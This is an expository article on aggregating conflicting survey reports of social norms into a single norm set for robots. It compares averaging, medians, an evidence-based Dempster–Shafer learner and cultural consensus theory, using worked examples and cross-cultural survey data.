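# Combining conflicting norm reports from different groups into one set of robot norms

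## Norm reports and what it takes to combine them

Robots are moving into homes, hospitals, hotels and public buildings, where people already follow many unwritten rules about noise, privacy, politeness and safety. A robot in these places needs its own norms about when to speak, what to record and whom to interrupt. Researchers usually look for these norms by asking people, in surveys or experiments, what a robot or a person should do in a given situation. The answers often differ between groups of respondents, but the robot still has to do one thing at a time, so somebody has to combine them into a single set of norms.

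Social choice theory is a collection of models and results about aggregating individual inputs, such as votes, preferences and judgments, into collective outputs (List, *Social Choice Theory*). Here the inputs are norm reports. A norm report is one respondent's answer on whether, and how strongly, a robot should or should not do something in a given context. The output is a norm set, which is all the norms the robot ends up with. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns everyone's norm reports into one norm set, such as averaging or majority vote.

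### What a norm is

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context. They add two conditions. A sufficient number of community members must demand of each other, to some degree, that they follow the instruction, and a sufficient number must in fact follow it. Written formally, a norm is a tuple:

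$N := \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$

$S$ is the community, $C$ the context and $A$ the action. $D$ is a deontic operator, which marks the action as required (a prescription), forbidden (a prohibition) or allowed (a permission). Its subscript $f$ is the force of the demand. $P$ is the prevalence of the norm, the extent to which the community obeys it. For a robot that assists nurses, one norm might be "be quiet in a patient's room". The hospital is the community, the patient's room is the context, being quiet is the action and the operator is a prescription. The force is how strongly people there insist on quiet, and the prevalence is how quiet they actually are.

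A norm's operator and force can be combined into a single number, the norm strength, which runs from -1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. Other scales exist, such as the one in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), which puts prohibited at 0, optional at 0.5 and prescribed at 1. A strength of 0.5 therefore means a middling prescription on the first scale and an optional action on the second.

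A norm's strength matters because the robot uses it to plan. In the design of Malle, Rosen and colleagues, a robot that cannot satisfy every norm at once picks the action with the lowest penalty for violated norms, and violating a stronger norm carries a larger penalty. The design also treats efficiency as a norm, with an example strength of +0.3. With that value, a robot in a hurry will skip a greeting if the aggregation rule gives "greet people" a strength of +0.2, but will stop to greet if the rule gives it +0.4.

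Norm strength, endorsement rate and prevalence are easy to confuse. Norm strength is how strongly an action is demanded or forbidden. The endorsement rate is the share of respondents who say that a norm holds, whatever strength they give it. Prevalence is how much people comply. For example, nearly everyone might agree that people should say goodbye when leaving an office, but consider it a small matter and often forget. Malle, Bello and Scheutz expect strength and prevalence to move together most of the time, but they deny that either reduces to the other. A norm can still be strongly demanded when compliance is already falling, and many people can follow a weakly demanded norm if doing so benefits them.

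The literature does not consistently separate these quantities. Malle, Rosen and colleagues define prevalence as obedience, but their experiment measures it by the proportion of people who say that a norm applies, which is an endorsement rate. The gap between obedience and endorsement is wider than usual for robots, because a building that has never had a robot has no robot behaviour to count. People can also be wrong about their own community. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2017) allows for an "illusory norm", which a person believes in although the community neither follows it nor expects anyone to.

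They also note that the "sufficient number" in the definition will typically be a majority but may vary with the type of norm and the community. The definition therefore already contains part of an aggregation rule, because saying that a norm exists requires deciding how many people are enough and which community is meant. When groups disagree about a robot, both points are in doubt.

A norm also differs from a preference. Taking milk in coffee is common, but nobody insists that others do it, so Malle, Bello and Scheutz count it as a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. Respondents seem able to tell norms from preferences if the question is clear. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) summarises a replication in which some participants listed what they would want to do in a pictured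 scene and others listed what the norms there required. The two lists overlapped but were clearly distinguishable.

### How researchers collect norm reports

One way to collect norm reports is the norm generation task, in which people list norms freely. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues showed 119 participants pictures of everyday places such as a library, a beach or a restaurant. Participants had up to 60 seconds per picture to type what one is supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there. Coders then merged different wordings of the same norm. People produced about six norms per scene, and fewer when asked about prohibitions. Agreement was modest, with an average of 37% of participants naming each of the ten most common prescriptions for a scene and 27% naming each of the ten most common prohibitions.

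The norm detection task (the 2021 paper calls it norm recognition) supplies the candidates instead. Participants see a scene and a series of 14 actions, and answer yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Half of the actions come from the norms that earlier participants listed most often for that scene, and half from other scenes. Agreement now looks very different:

| Norm type | "Yes" to norms listed for this scene | "Yes" to norms listed for other scenes |
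|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% |

So an endorsement rate depends heavily on the task that produced it. Even the five most common prescriptions and permissions had reached only 30% to 75% in free listing. Some of the rise is real agreement that the listing task missed, because nobody can type every norm they think of in a minute. Some of it may be that participants tend to say yes, since about half also accepted prescriptions taken from elsewhere. Free listing also complicates aggregation, because a respondent who does not mention filming has not reported that filming is fine.

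Neither task measures the strength of a norm. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) provides a scale for this, made of ordinary English words. Over four studies, participants ranked or rated terms by how strong a demand they express, and Malle kept the terms that people reliably told apart. The prohibition terms run from "frowned upon" through "objectionable", "unacceptable" and "barred" to "forbidden". The prescription terms run from "suggested" through "encouraged", "called for" and "expected" to "required". Participants agreed well on the order, but Malle leaves open whether the steps between the words are equal in size.

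Plain appropriateness ratings are more common. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) uses a US survey with about 40 ratings for each of 555 behaviour-situation pairs, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Such a scale captures prohibitions reasonably well but is less useful for obligations, because people can give a 9 both to actions they consider required and to actions they consider entirely appropriate but optional.

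What researchers keep after the survey also matters. Many models of robot behaviour learn from ratings already averaged over respondents, which may hide meaningful disagreement, according to *StARS* (2026), a paper on fitting robot actions to individual users. Averaging also fixes the aggregation rule for anyone who uses the data later, because they cannot recover from a published mean how many people objected, or which ones. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a collection of human judgments on companion robots, instead keeps each respondent's preferred action together with their positive and negative judgments on the same candidate actions. Each respondent has a pseudonymous identifier, so researchers can follow a person's answers across questions.

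### A survey of household robots in two countries

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, asked people in the United States and China the same questions about a household robot. After discarding unfinished, rushed and inattentive responses, they had 301 American and 435 Chinese respondents, all from online survey platforms. The team wrote the survey in English, translated it into Chinese, and checked the translation by translating it back.

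Every respondent read 15 scenarios, most of which involved two or three conflicting norms, with one possible robot action for each norm (39 actions in total). In one scenario, the robot overhears during a dinner at its owner's home that a guest may be allergic to something in the next dish. It can interrupt and tell everyone, putting safety first, discreetly tell only the owner, out of consideration for people's feelings, or do nothing, out of respect for table manners. Respondents rated each option separately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could agree with two incompatible options. The researchers also varied the details at random. In this scenario, the allergy was slight or severe, the guests were friends or family, and either the owner or the robot was serving, which makes eight versions.

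They published results for six of the 15 scenarios. In one, a robot that has learned to keep right in a hallway meets a person walking towards it on the same side. Both samples wanted the robot to give way, and they differed only in how strongly they opposed its staying put (a mean of 3.34 for Chinese respondents, who were less opposed, and 2.65 for Americans). In another scenario, the robot is ordering groceries and lacks a detail such as the owner's preferred payment method. Both samples liked it best if the robot asked, but they fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint of 4 on whether it should look the information up in the purchase history instead (a mean of 3.72 for Americans and 4.47 for Chinese respondents). A manufacturer that sells one robot in both countries would need some way to resolve the second disagreement.

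These ratings are closer to preferences than to reports of community norms, and Li and colleagues mostly call them preferences. The scenarios treat the respondent as the robot's owner ("your robot", "inform you") and ask for the respondent's own opinion, not what people in their community demand of each other. However, the options contain the word "should", so the answers are not quite statements of personal taste.

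Agreement also differs from norm strength. A 7 for "the robot should interrupt" may mean that interrupting is vital, or that the respondent is quite sure interrupting is slightly better than keeping quiet. A 1 may mean that the robot must not interrupt, or only that it need not. Anyone who converts these ratings to the scale from -1 to +1 has to choose between these readings without being able to tell from the data which is right. The survey does, however, provide real disagreement between two groups about the same robot actions.

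### What to ask of an aggregation rule

Social choice theorists compare aggregation rules by listing properties a good rule might have and checking which rules have them. Most of the work closest to norms concerns yes-or-no questions, so the properties have to be adapted somewhat to cover graded strengths.

A rule for combining reports treats respondents equally if the norm set stays the same when any two of them swap answers. The literature calls this anonymity. It rules out a dictator, a single person whose view always prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Arrow's Theorem* includes non-dictatorship among the theorem's conditions. Anonymity protects only individuals, so a group with more respondents can still carry more weight.

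Respect for unanimity is the least controversial property. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) states that if all individuals accept a judgment, the collective should too. For graded reports, a weak reading is that a robot must not do what everyone forbids. A stronger reading adds that if everyone reports exactly -0.5, the result is also -0.5.

The version of monotonicity in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) requires that additional support for something the rule already accepts never cause the rule to reject it. That paper is about combining diagrams of which arguments attack which, but the idea applies directly to norm strengths. If one respondent reports a norm as stronger than before and nobody else changes their report, the robot's norm must not become weaker. Under a rule without this property, a respondent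 could get a norm dropped by supporting it.

Independence between questions means that the robot's norm on filming depends only on what people reported about filming. A designer can then add a question about greetings without changing the norm on filming, and respondents gain nothing on one question by exaggerating on another. However, the rule cannot account for links between questions, even though many norms are linked.

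The last property, logical consistency, concerns those links. Suppose a norm set requires the robot to film every visitor, requires it to announce aloud whenever it films, and forbids it to speak in the lobby. No robot can obey all three. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) presents the standard demand, which is that the output must be free of contradictions, answer every question, and include whatever follows logically from its answers. Designers can handle a gap in the answers by choosing a default, which is what the robot does where the rule has produced no norm. They can't handle a contradiction in the same way, because whatever the robot does will then break a norm.

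These properties can conflict, even though each sounds modest. An impossibility result is a theorem that no rule can have all the properties on some list. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, cautions against reading such theorems as proof that aggregation cannot be done. She writes that there are too many ways to do it, that each may give a different collective decision, and that one has to ask which way suits the problem.

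### The lobby example

This is a constructed case, and its numbers come from no survey. A robot works in the lobby of a building that three groups use. Group A makes up 55% of respondents, group B 25% and group C 20%, and all members of a group answer alike. They report norm strengths for three things the robot might do:

| Action | A (55%) | B (25%) | C (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting passers-by aloud | +0.4 | +0.2 | -0.9 |
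| Recording video | +0.3 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Interrupting a conversation to warn of a minor hazard | -0.2 | +0.9 | -0.1 |

Malle's word scale helps interpret the numbers. Rescaling his ratings from 1–11 to 0–1 puts "suggested" at about 0.44 and "required" at about 0.93. On the prohibition side, "objectionable" is at about -0.49 and "barred" at about -0.85. Group A would more or less suggest that the robot greet people, while group C considers greeting somewhat worse than barred. Groups B and C find the filming objectionable. Group B nearly requires the warning, and the other two groups dislike the interruption less strongly than "frowned upon" implies.

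Each row shows a different kind of conflict. On greetings, the smallest group strongly objects to something the others mildly want. The largest group mildly favours filming, while both smaller groups moderately oppose it. One group cares a great deal about the warning, while the other two lean the opposite way but hardly care.

This case is simpler than a real survey. Everyone belongs to exactly one group and agrees with the rest of it, and a -0.5 from group B has the same force as a -0.5 from group C. The robot can also do any of the three actions without the others, so every combination of answers is consistent. Inconsistency can arise only if someone adds a norm that links two of the actions, such as a duty to announce aloud that the camera is on.

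## Averaging norm strengths

The most direct way to combine norm reports is to average the reported strengths. The average can give equal weight to each person or to each group.

Let $s_i(a)$ be the strength that respondent $i$ reports for action $a$, on the scale from -1 to +1. With $n$ respondents in $G$ groups, where group $g$ has $n_g$ members and its own mean is $\bar{s}_g(a)$, the respondent-weighted mean is

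$\bar{s}_{resp}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(a) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar{s}_g(a)$

and the group-weighted mean is

$\bar{s}_{group}(a) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \bar{s}_g(a)$

The two means are equal when every group has the same number of respondents. Otherwise, the respondent-weighted mean gives more weight to groups from which the researchers happened to recruit more members.

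### The case for averaging

The main attraction of averaging is that it uses intensity. The political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether the majority principle still makes sense if the minority prefers its alternative "much more passionately" than the majority prefers the opposite. Balinski and Laraki (2017) quote this passage against simple majority voting in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*. A mean can reflect that difference in intensity, unlike a head count. People also seem able to provide the information needed, since Malle found that they consistently distinguish grades of prohibition and prescription.

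Averaging also does well on most of the properties from the previous section. The mean lies between the lowest and highest reports, so it respects unanimity. Raising one report can only raise the mean, and each action's mean depends only on the reports about that action. The respondent-weighted version treats all respondents equally, whereas the group-weighted version gives more weight to a member of a small group than to a member of a large one.

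Since every action ends up with a number, the robot can rank all its options without cycles. Pairwise majority votes can produce cycles, in which a first option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. In *Voting with evaluations*, Macé gives the approach a formal basis by studying utilitarian rules, which add up voters' evaluations, and characterising range voting, where evaluations run from 0 to 1, by a set of axioms.

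The mean also changes smoothly with the data. One respondent among $n$ can move it by at most $2/n$, so in a survey of 500 people, someone who switches from "forbidden" to "required" shifts the norm by 0.004. Averaging needs only group means and sample sizes, so it is one of the few rules that work on results published as tables of means.

### Averaging in current research

Many studies of norms average people's ratings without treating averaging as one of several possible ways to combine them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* takes the mean rating of its American participants as the norm and scores people and language models by their distance from it. This assumes that a rating of appropriateness is mostly an estimate of a standard the whole society shares, so a participant whose ratings are far from the mean has estimated badly. By that measure,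 GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was more accurate than all 555 participants.

The premise may hold for many everyday norms within one country, and the paper lists its restriction to the United States as a limitation. But even within one country, a mean can hide a split in opinion. Running at a football game has a mean of 4.55 on the scale from 0 to 9, almost exactly the midpoint. That could result from everyone giving a middling answer, or from half giving very low answers and half very high ones. The paper's standard errors suggest that such splits occur. The largest is 0.53, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 3.4 points with about 40 ratings per scenario. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale would give 2.9, so people's answers in that scenario must have leaned towards opposite ends.

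The largest application uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom an autonomous car should spare when it cannot avoid harming someone. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million voters. For each voter, it fitted a preference vector, a list of numbers giving the weight the voter puts on each feature of the outcomes. It then averaged the vectors. A car following this method would score its options with the average vector and choose the option with the highest score.

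### A norm learner, step by step

An algorithm can also involve averaging without appearing to. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) built a learner that processes yes-or-no answers from the norm detection task, one respondent at a time. The learner uses whether respondents endorse a norm and ignores how strongly they hold it.

For each norm the learner keeps an interval $[\alpha, \beta]$ between 0 and 1. The lower end is the belief, meaning the total evidence for the norm. The upper end is the plausibility, meaning everything that does not count against it. Both come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that can represent having no information. The learner then proceeds as follows:

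1. It starts every norm at [0, 1], which stands for complete ignorance.
2. It reads one respondent's answers about all the actions in a scene. Taken alone, a "yes" puts both the belief and the plausibility of that norm at 1, and a "no" puts both at 0.
3. It mixes the old values with the new ones:

   $Bel_{new} = p_1 \cdot Bel_{old} + p_2 \cdot Bel_{report}$

   $Pl_{new} = p_1 \cdot Pl_{old} + p_2 \cdot Pl_{report}$

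   where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are positive and add up to 1.
4. It moves on to the next respondent, and stops when there are none left.

Step 3 takes a weighted mean of the old belief and the new report. Sarathy and colleagues use it in place of Dempster's original rule for combining evidence, which has trouble with conflicting reports. They treated all respondents as equally reliable. In their data, 42% said that talking was permitted in a library, and the learner produced the interval [0.27, 0.64]. Its centre is about 0.46, fairly close to that 42%. Because the interval includes values above and below 0.5, somebody still has to decide whether the robot may talk.

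With fixed weights, the width of the interval depends on how many people answered and is unaffected by disagreement among them. Each report adds the same amount to both ends of the interval, whether it is a yes or a no, so each step just multiplies the width by $p_1$, and the width after $n$ reports is $p_1^n$. Sarathy and colleagues write that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among the respondents, but their results don't support this. Every respondent permitted reading in the library, and its interval, [0.63, 1.0], is just as wide as the one for talking.

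The learner therefore can't distinguish one divided community from two opposed ones. Suppose 40 people give 20 yeses and 20 noes about talking in a library. They might be a single community with no clear norm, or two communities of 20, where everyone in one permits talking and everyone in the other doesn't. The interval is the same in both cases if the answers arrive in the same order. In the second case, the robot could satisfy everyone by talking only where the first community sits, but it couldn't learn this from the interval.

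Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, encountered a small version of this when they used the same representation of norms on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They took Pepper to ten places on a university campus, two of each kind, where an experimenter answered its questions. The experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second. Pepper's interval for talking quietly in a library widened from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5], although the experimenter had given a definite answer for each library.

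Fixed weights also favour whoever reports last. Each new report gets weight $p_2$, and every later report multiplies that weight by $p_1$. Suppose $p_2 = 0.1$ and the learner keeps a single point estimate that starts at 0. Twenty yeses raise the estimate to 0.88, and twenty noes then lower it to 0.11. If the noes come first, the same forty reports end at 0.88. In both cases, the group that answers second has 88% of the total weight, the group that answers first has 11%, and the starting value has the rest. If the learner tracked the full interval, it would be only 0.015 wide in either case, so the robot would be almost certain of its conclusion, even though that conclusion would depend on which group answered last.

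A companion paper, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), describes runs that processed 30 participants' answers in a fixed order and others that went through them repeatedly in random order. The end points were very similar. That is reassuring for a survey, where the researcher can shuffle the answers to mix the groups, but a robot that spends its first month with one group and its second with another gets unshuffled data. Some sensitivity to order is useful when norms change over time, and Sarathy and colleagues present it as something designers can tune. A designer who doesn't want it can let $p_2$ shrink, using $1/(t+1)$ for the $t$-th report. Every report then ends up with the same weight, and the centre of the interval settles near the endorsement rate.

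Mixing contexts distorts the result similarly. Sarathy and colleagues also simulated an agent that was unsure of the boundary between the library and a boardroom. Everyone permitted talking in the boardroom, and the agent counted some of those reports toward its library norm. Its interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], which excludes the true value of 0.42.

### Averaging the answers of two countries

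The survey of household robots by Li and colleagues shows the effect of averaging on real disagreement. In one scenario, someone asks the robot to judge an outfit, and it can answer honestly or tactfully. In another, a fire or burst pipe threatens the robot's owner in the bathroom, and the robot can go straight in or knock first. Respondents rated each option separately, so the natural rule is to pick the option with the higher mean rating.

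| Option | US (301) | China (435) | Respondent-weighted | Group-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit: be honest | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Outfit: be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Bathroom: go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 4.96 |
| Bathroom: knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 4.60 | 4.56 |

The two countries prefer opposite options in both scenarios. The combined averages match the American preference both times, although Americans make up only 41% of the respondents, because their preferences were stronger. In the outfit scenario, Americans rated honesty 1.46 points above tact, while Chinese respondents rated tact 0.45 points above honesty. In the bathroom scenario, the gaps were 1.03 for Americans and 0.23 for Chinese respondents. Chinese respondents would have had to make up more than 76% of the sample to reverse the outfit result and more than 82% to reverse the bathroom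 result. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so weighting the samples by population would reverse the outfit result and barely preserve the bathroom result.

A larger gap may mean that Americans cared more, or only that they used more of the scale. Averaging treats the ratings as directly comparable in either case.

The outfit figures also average over three cases, in which the outfit belongs to the robot's owner, a friend or a stranger. Chinese respondents preferred tact for the owner (5.40 against 4.16) and for a friend (5.63 against 4.20), but honesty for a stranger (5.61 against 4.47). The relationship made no significant difference among Americans, so their overall means can be used for all three cases. On that assumption, the respondent-weighted mean favours tact for the owner (4.80 to 4.67) and for friends (4.94 to 4.69). It favours honesty only for strangers,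 where the two countries agree. A designer who averaged over the cases first would therefore build a robot that is blunt with its owner, even though the weighted mean for that case favours tact.

### Averaging in the lobby

In the lobby example, the two means give different norm sets:

| Action | Respondent-weighted | Group-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting passers-by aloud | +0.09 | -0.10 |
| Recording video | -0.06 | -0.23 |
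| Interrupting to warn of a minor hazard | +0.095 | +0.20 |

With respondent weights, the robot greets people, does not film, and gives the warning. These are exactly group B's answers, although B has only a quarter of the respondents. They match the answers of group A, which has 55%, only on greetings. With group weights, the robot gives the warning but neither greets people nor films. No group reported that combination, and it differs from A's answers on all three actions.

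B prevails on the warning because it reports +0.9 and the other two groups hardly care. An intense minority can win in this way, but only within limits, because nobody can report more than 1. If a minority makes up a share $w$ of the respondents, it can outweigh everyone else only if their average strength in the opposite direction is below

$\frac{w}{1-w}$

For B that limit is 0.33, and the others oppose the warning at an average of 0.17, so B can prevail. For C, with 20%, the limit is 0.25. The others favour greetings at an average of 0.34, so under respondent weights C would lose on greetings even if it reported -1. A minority of 5% can prevail only if the others' average opposition is below 0.053, which is close to indifference.

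The means are also all close to zero, because opposing reports cancel out. A strength of +0.09 means the action is nearly optional, even though C reported -0.9. With the earlier example's efficiency norm of +0.3, a robot in a hurry would skip the greeting and the warning too, so B's preference on the warning might not be followed when the robot is busy. An action that half the respondents require and half forbid would average to 0, and the robot would treat it exactly like one that nobody minds.

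### Why averaging has a reputation for favouring majorities

Many critics of averaging have the opposite objection, that it gives minorities too little influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse the Moral Machine method with two groups, each internally unanimous. The minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, and every preference vector has length 1. When the groups disagree on a choice, the mean vector yields the minority's preferred option less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, even if everybody reports truthfully. This fraction falls further as the groups' preferences move apart.

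Under their formulas, the minority wins a fraction of disputed choices equal to the angle between the majority's vector and the mean vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. For example, a minority of 25% wins about 20% of the disputes when its vector is at right angles to the majority's, 16% when the angle is 120 degrees, and only 9% when it is 150 degrees.

This is compatible with B's success in the lobby, because fixing the length of every vector removes most of B's advantage. Respondents can still say that one feature matters more than another, but not that the whole question matters more to them than to other people. When everyone's total intensity is equal, the larger group wins most disputes. The strengths in the lobby aren't constrained this way, so B can report a high strength for the warning and a low one for greetings without trading one off against the other.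 Whether averaging favours majorities or minorities with intense views therefore depends on what designers do to the reports before averaging them.

Training one model on everyone's data can have a similar effect to averaging preference vectors. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tried this with Moral Machine data from different countries, using choices picked for high disagreement. The combined model performed much like approval voting, where the option with the most supporters wins. This suggests a bias towards majority and plurality opinions, though the experiment was small and the paper presents it as a starting point for further work.

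### The median as a reply

The standard way to keep a few extreme reports from skewing the result is to use the median, the middle report when all the reports are in order. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* recounts that Galton argued for the median in a 1907 paper, "One Vote, One Value", with examples such as a jury setting damages. Its chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". He argued that a majority of voters would consider any value other than the median too high or too low.

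The mean minimizes the total squared distance to the reports, so the further a report is from the others, the more it shifts the mean. The median minimizes the total distance, so if a report is already above the median, raising it further does not change the median.

The median also works on a scale whose terms are ordered but not evenly spaced. Balinski and Laraki's voting method, majority judgment, uses grades in words such as "good" or "poor". Each candidate gets the middle grade, with a further procedure for ties, so nobody has to decide how many points separate "good" from "poor". This would suit norm strengths, because Malle's terms have a reliable order but may not be evenly spaced. The median of "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" is "unacceptable" whatever numbers the words stand for.

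In the lobby, however, the median returns group A's answers, which are +0.4 on greetings, +0.3 on filming and -0.2 on the warning. A has 55% of the respondents and they all answer alike, so the middle report is always one of theirs. The median would stay the same even if B and C changed all their answers to -1. Feffer and colleagues find the same in their model, where the majority always prevails if you take the median of each component of the preference vectors, even when both groups are truthful. They suggest that this might be considered worse than averaging.

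Balinski and Laraki nevertheless present majority judgment as a solution to Dahl's problem, because it sometimes lets an intense minority defeat an apathetic majority. This can happen only if the majority's grades are spread out, so the median protects an intense minority least where the majority group is most uniform. Suppose five people grade two ways for a robot to attract attention, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Three slightly prefer a soft voice to a flashing light, and grade the voice 5, 3 and 2 and the light 4, 2 and 1. The other two give the voice 1 and the light 5. The voice then has a median of 2 and the light a median of 4, so the minority wins. If the three had agreed on a grade for each option, those grades would have been the medians and the voice would have won.

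The median also changes less smoothly than the mean. If A's share of the lobby falls from 51% to 49%, the median strength for filming drops from +0.3 to -0.5, while the respondent-weighted mean only moves from -0.09 to -0.11. A survey could easily misjudge a group's share by two points, which here would turn a mild prescription to film into a prohibition.

Taking the median of the three group strengths removes the dependence on head counts. The medians are +0.2 for greetings, -0.5 for filming and -0.1 for the warning, so the robot greets people and neither films nor interrupts. Group A no longer gets its way on every norm, but intensity is again lost. B's +0.9 for the warning has the same effect as a report of 0 would.

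## Treating reports as evidence of one underlying norm

On the evidence view, a community has one norm on each question, and its members report that norm with some error. Anyone who combines their reports is estimating a fact, and has no reason to compromise with the mistaken ones. Averaging is a compromise between people who disagree, which makes sense if they want different things, but less so if some of them are wrong about the norm.

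The evidence view fits the definition of a norm fairly well, because what members of a community demand of each other is a fact about them that a respondent can get wrong. People who believe in an illusory norm make this mistake. Respondents also misread questions, guess, and click through surveys carelessly.

### Why a majority can know more than its members

The classic argument for pooling reports is the jury theorem, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number $n$ of people each give the correct one with probability $p$, independently of each other. The majority is then correct with probability

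$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises with $n$ and approaches 1. Suppose a hospital has a norm against interrupting nurses while they count out medicines, and each employee has a 60% chance of reporting it correctly. The majority report is correct 65% of the time with three employees, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. A robot could therefore learn the norm reliably from a large group of people who are individually not much more accurate than chance.

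If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less reliable. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of 101 people is correct only 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that people's errors are independent. If all 101 employees repeat what one trainer told them, their majority is only as reliable as the trainer. Finally, the theorem assumes that a single answer is correct for everyone, which is in doubt when groups disagree.

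### Estimating who knows the norm

Some people know a community's norms better than others, so it would help to give their answers more weight, but there is no list of correct answers to check them against. Anthropologists face the same problem when their informants disagree. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a method for this problem, cultural consensus theory, which estimates how much each informant knows from how often that informant agrees with the others. The theory assumes that people who know the answer will agree on it, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

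The model assumes that one answer key applies to all informants, that they answer independently of each other, and that each informant has the same competence on every question. Informant $i$'s competence $D_i$ is the probability of knowing the answer. An informant who doesn't know it picks one of the $L$ options at random, so the probability of a correct answer is $D_i + (1-D_i)/L$. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

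$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$

The researcher can observe $M_{ij}$ without the answer key. Solving for the competences gives

$D_i D_j = \frac{L M_{ij} - 1}{L - 1}$

which is the rate of agreement corrected for guessing. Three informants are enough to find the individual values. Suppose that on a long yes-or-no questionnaire, informants 1 and 2 agree on 78% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 67.5%. The products of their competences are then 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $D_1^2 = 0.64$, so the competences are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, and Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to find the values that fit best.

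Bayes' theorem then turns the competences into weights. On a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely, an informant's answer gets the weight $\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$. The weight is about 2.2 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.41 for a competence of 0.2, so it takes six of the weaker informants to outweigh the stronger one. If everyone is equally competent, the method reduces to majority rule.

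Romney and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge and estimated each student's competence from agreement alone. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from the real answer key, and the method recovered the correct answer to every question but one. The exception was whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students wrongly believed. Responses from just four of the students, two of them with low scores, were enough to get 37 of the 40 answers right.

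These tests show that agreement can reveal knowledge when questions have correct answers. They support using the method on norms less strongly, because the answers to general knowledge questions don't depend on what the respondents think. Romney and colleagues restrict the model to shared beliefs and say that "preference" data need other models. The household robot survey by Li and colleagues probably falls outside the model's scope, since it asked respondents for their own opinions. A question such as "what do people in this building expect of the robot?" suits the method better than "what should the robot do?"

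Cultural consensus models also need several questions to estimate competence, so they can't help a designer who has asked only one question, about filming. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes this requirement and offers an alternative that works on a single question by using respondents' predictions of what others will answer.

### Testing for a single culture

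The evidence view has an advantage over averaging because its main assumption can be tested. If there is one answer key, a single factor (competence) should explain nearly all the agreement between informants. Romney and colleagues therefore require the first factor to be several times as large as the second, and every informant to have a positive value on the first factor. A negative value would mean that the informant reliably gives wrong answers.

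Informants in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases, and their answers passed the test for shared beliefs on one question and failed it on another. When 24 informants judged which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. When 23 informants judged which diseases called for cold medicines, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the values on the first factor were negative. The researchers suspected that there were two cultures and reran the analysis on the 12 informants with positive values, but their answers also failed the test. The researchers concluded that these informants shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

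The lobby example also fails the test. If positive strengths count as yes and negative ones as no, any two of the groups agree on exactly one of the three actions. Guessing would produce agreement on half, so the corrected agreement is -1/3 for every pair. No set of competences can produce this, because three numbers cannot all have opposite signs to each other. Three questions are far too few for a real test, but the result clearly points against one underlying norm, and a careful analyst would stop before estimating any answers.

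The method detects an even split in a community, but it can miss a small minority with its own norms. Suppose two internally unanimous groups make up 90% and 10% of a sample and agree with each other on 60% of the yes-or-no questions. The corrected agreement between them is then 0.2, and the first factor is more than nine times as large as the second, so the data pass the test. The model assigns members of the minority a competence of about 0.22, as if they didn't know the majority's norms.

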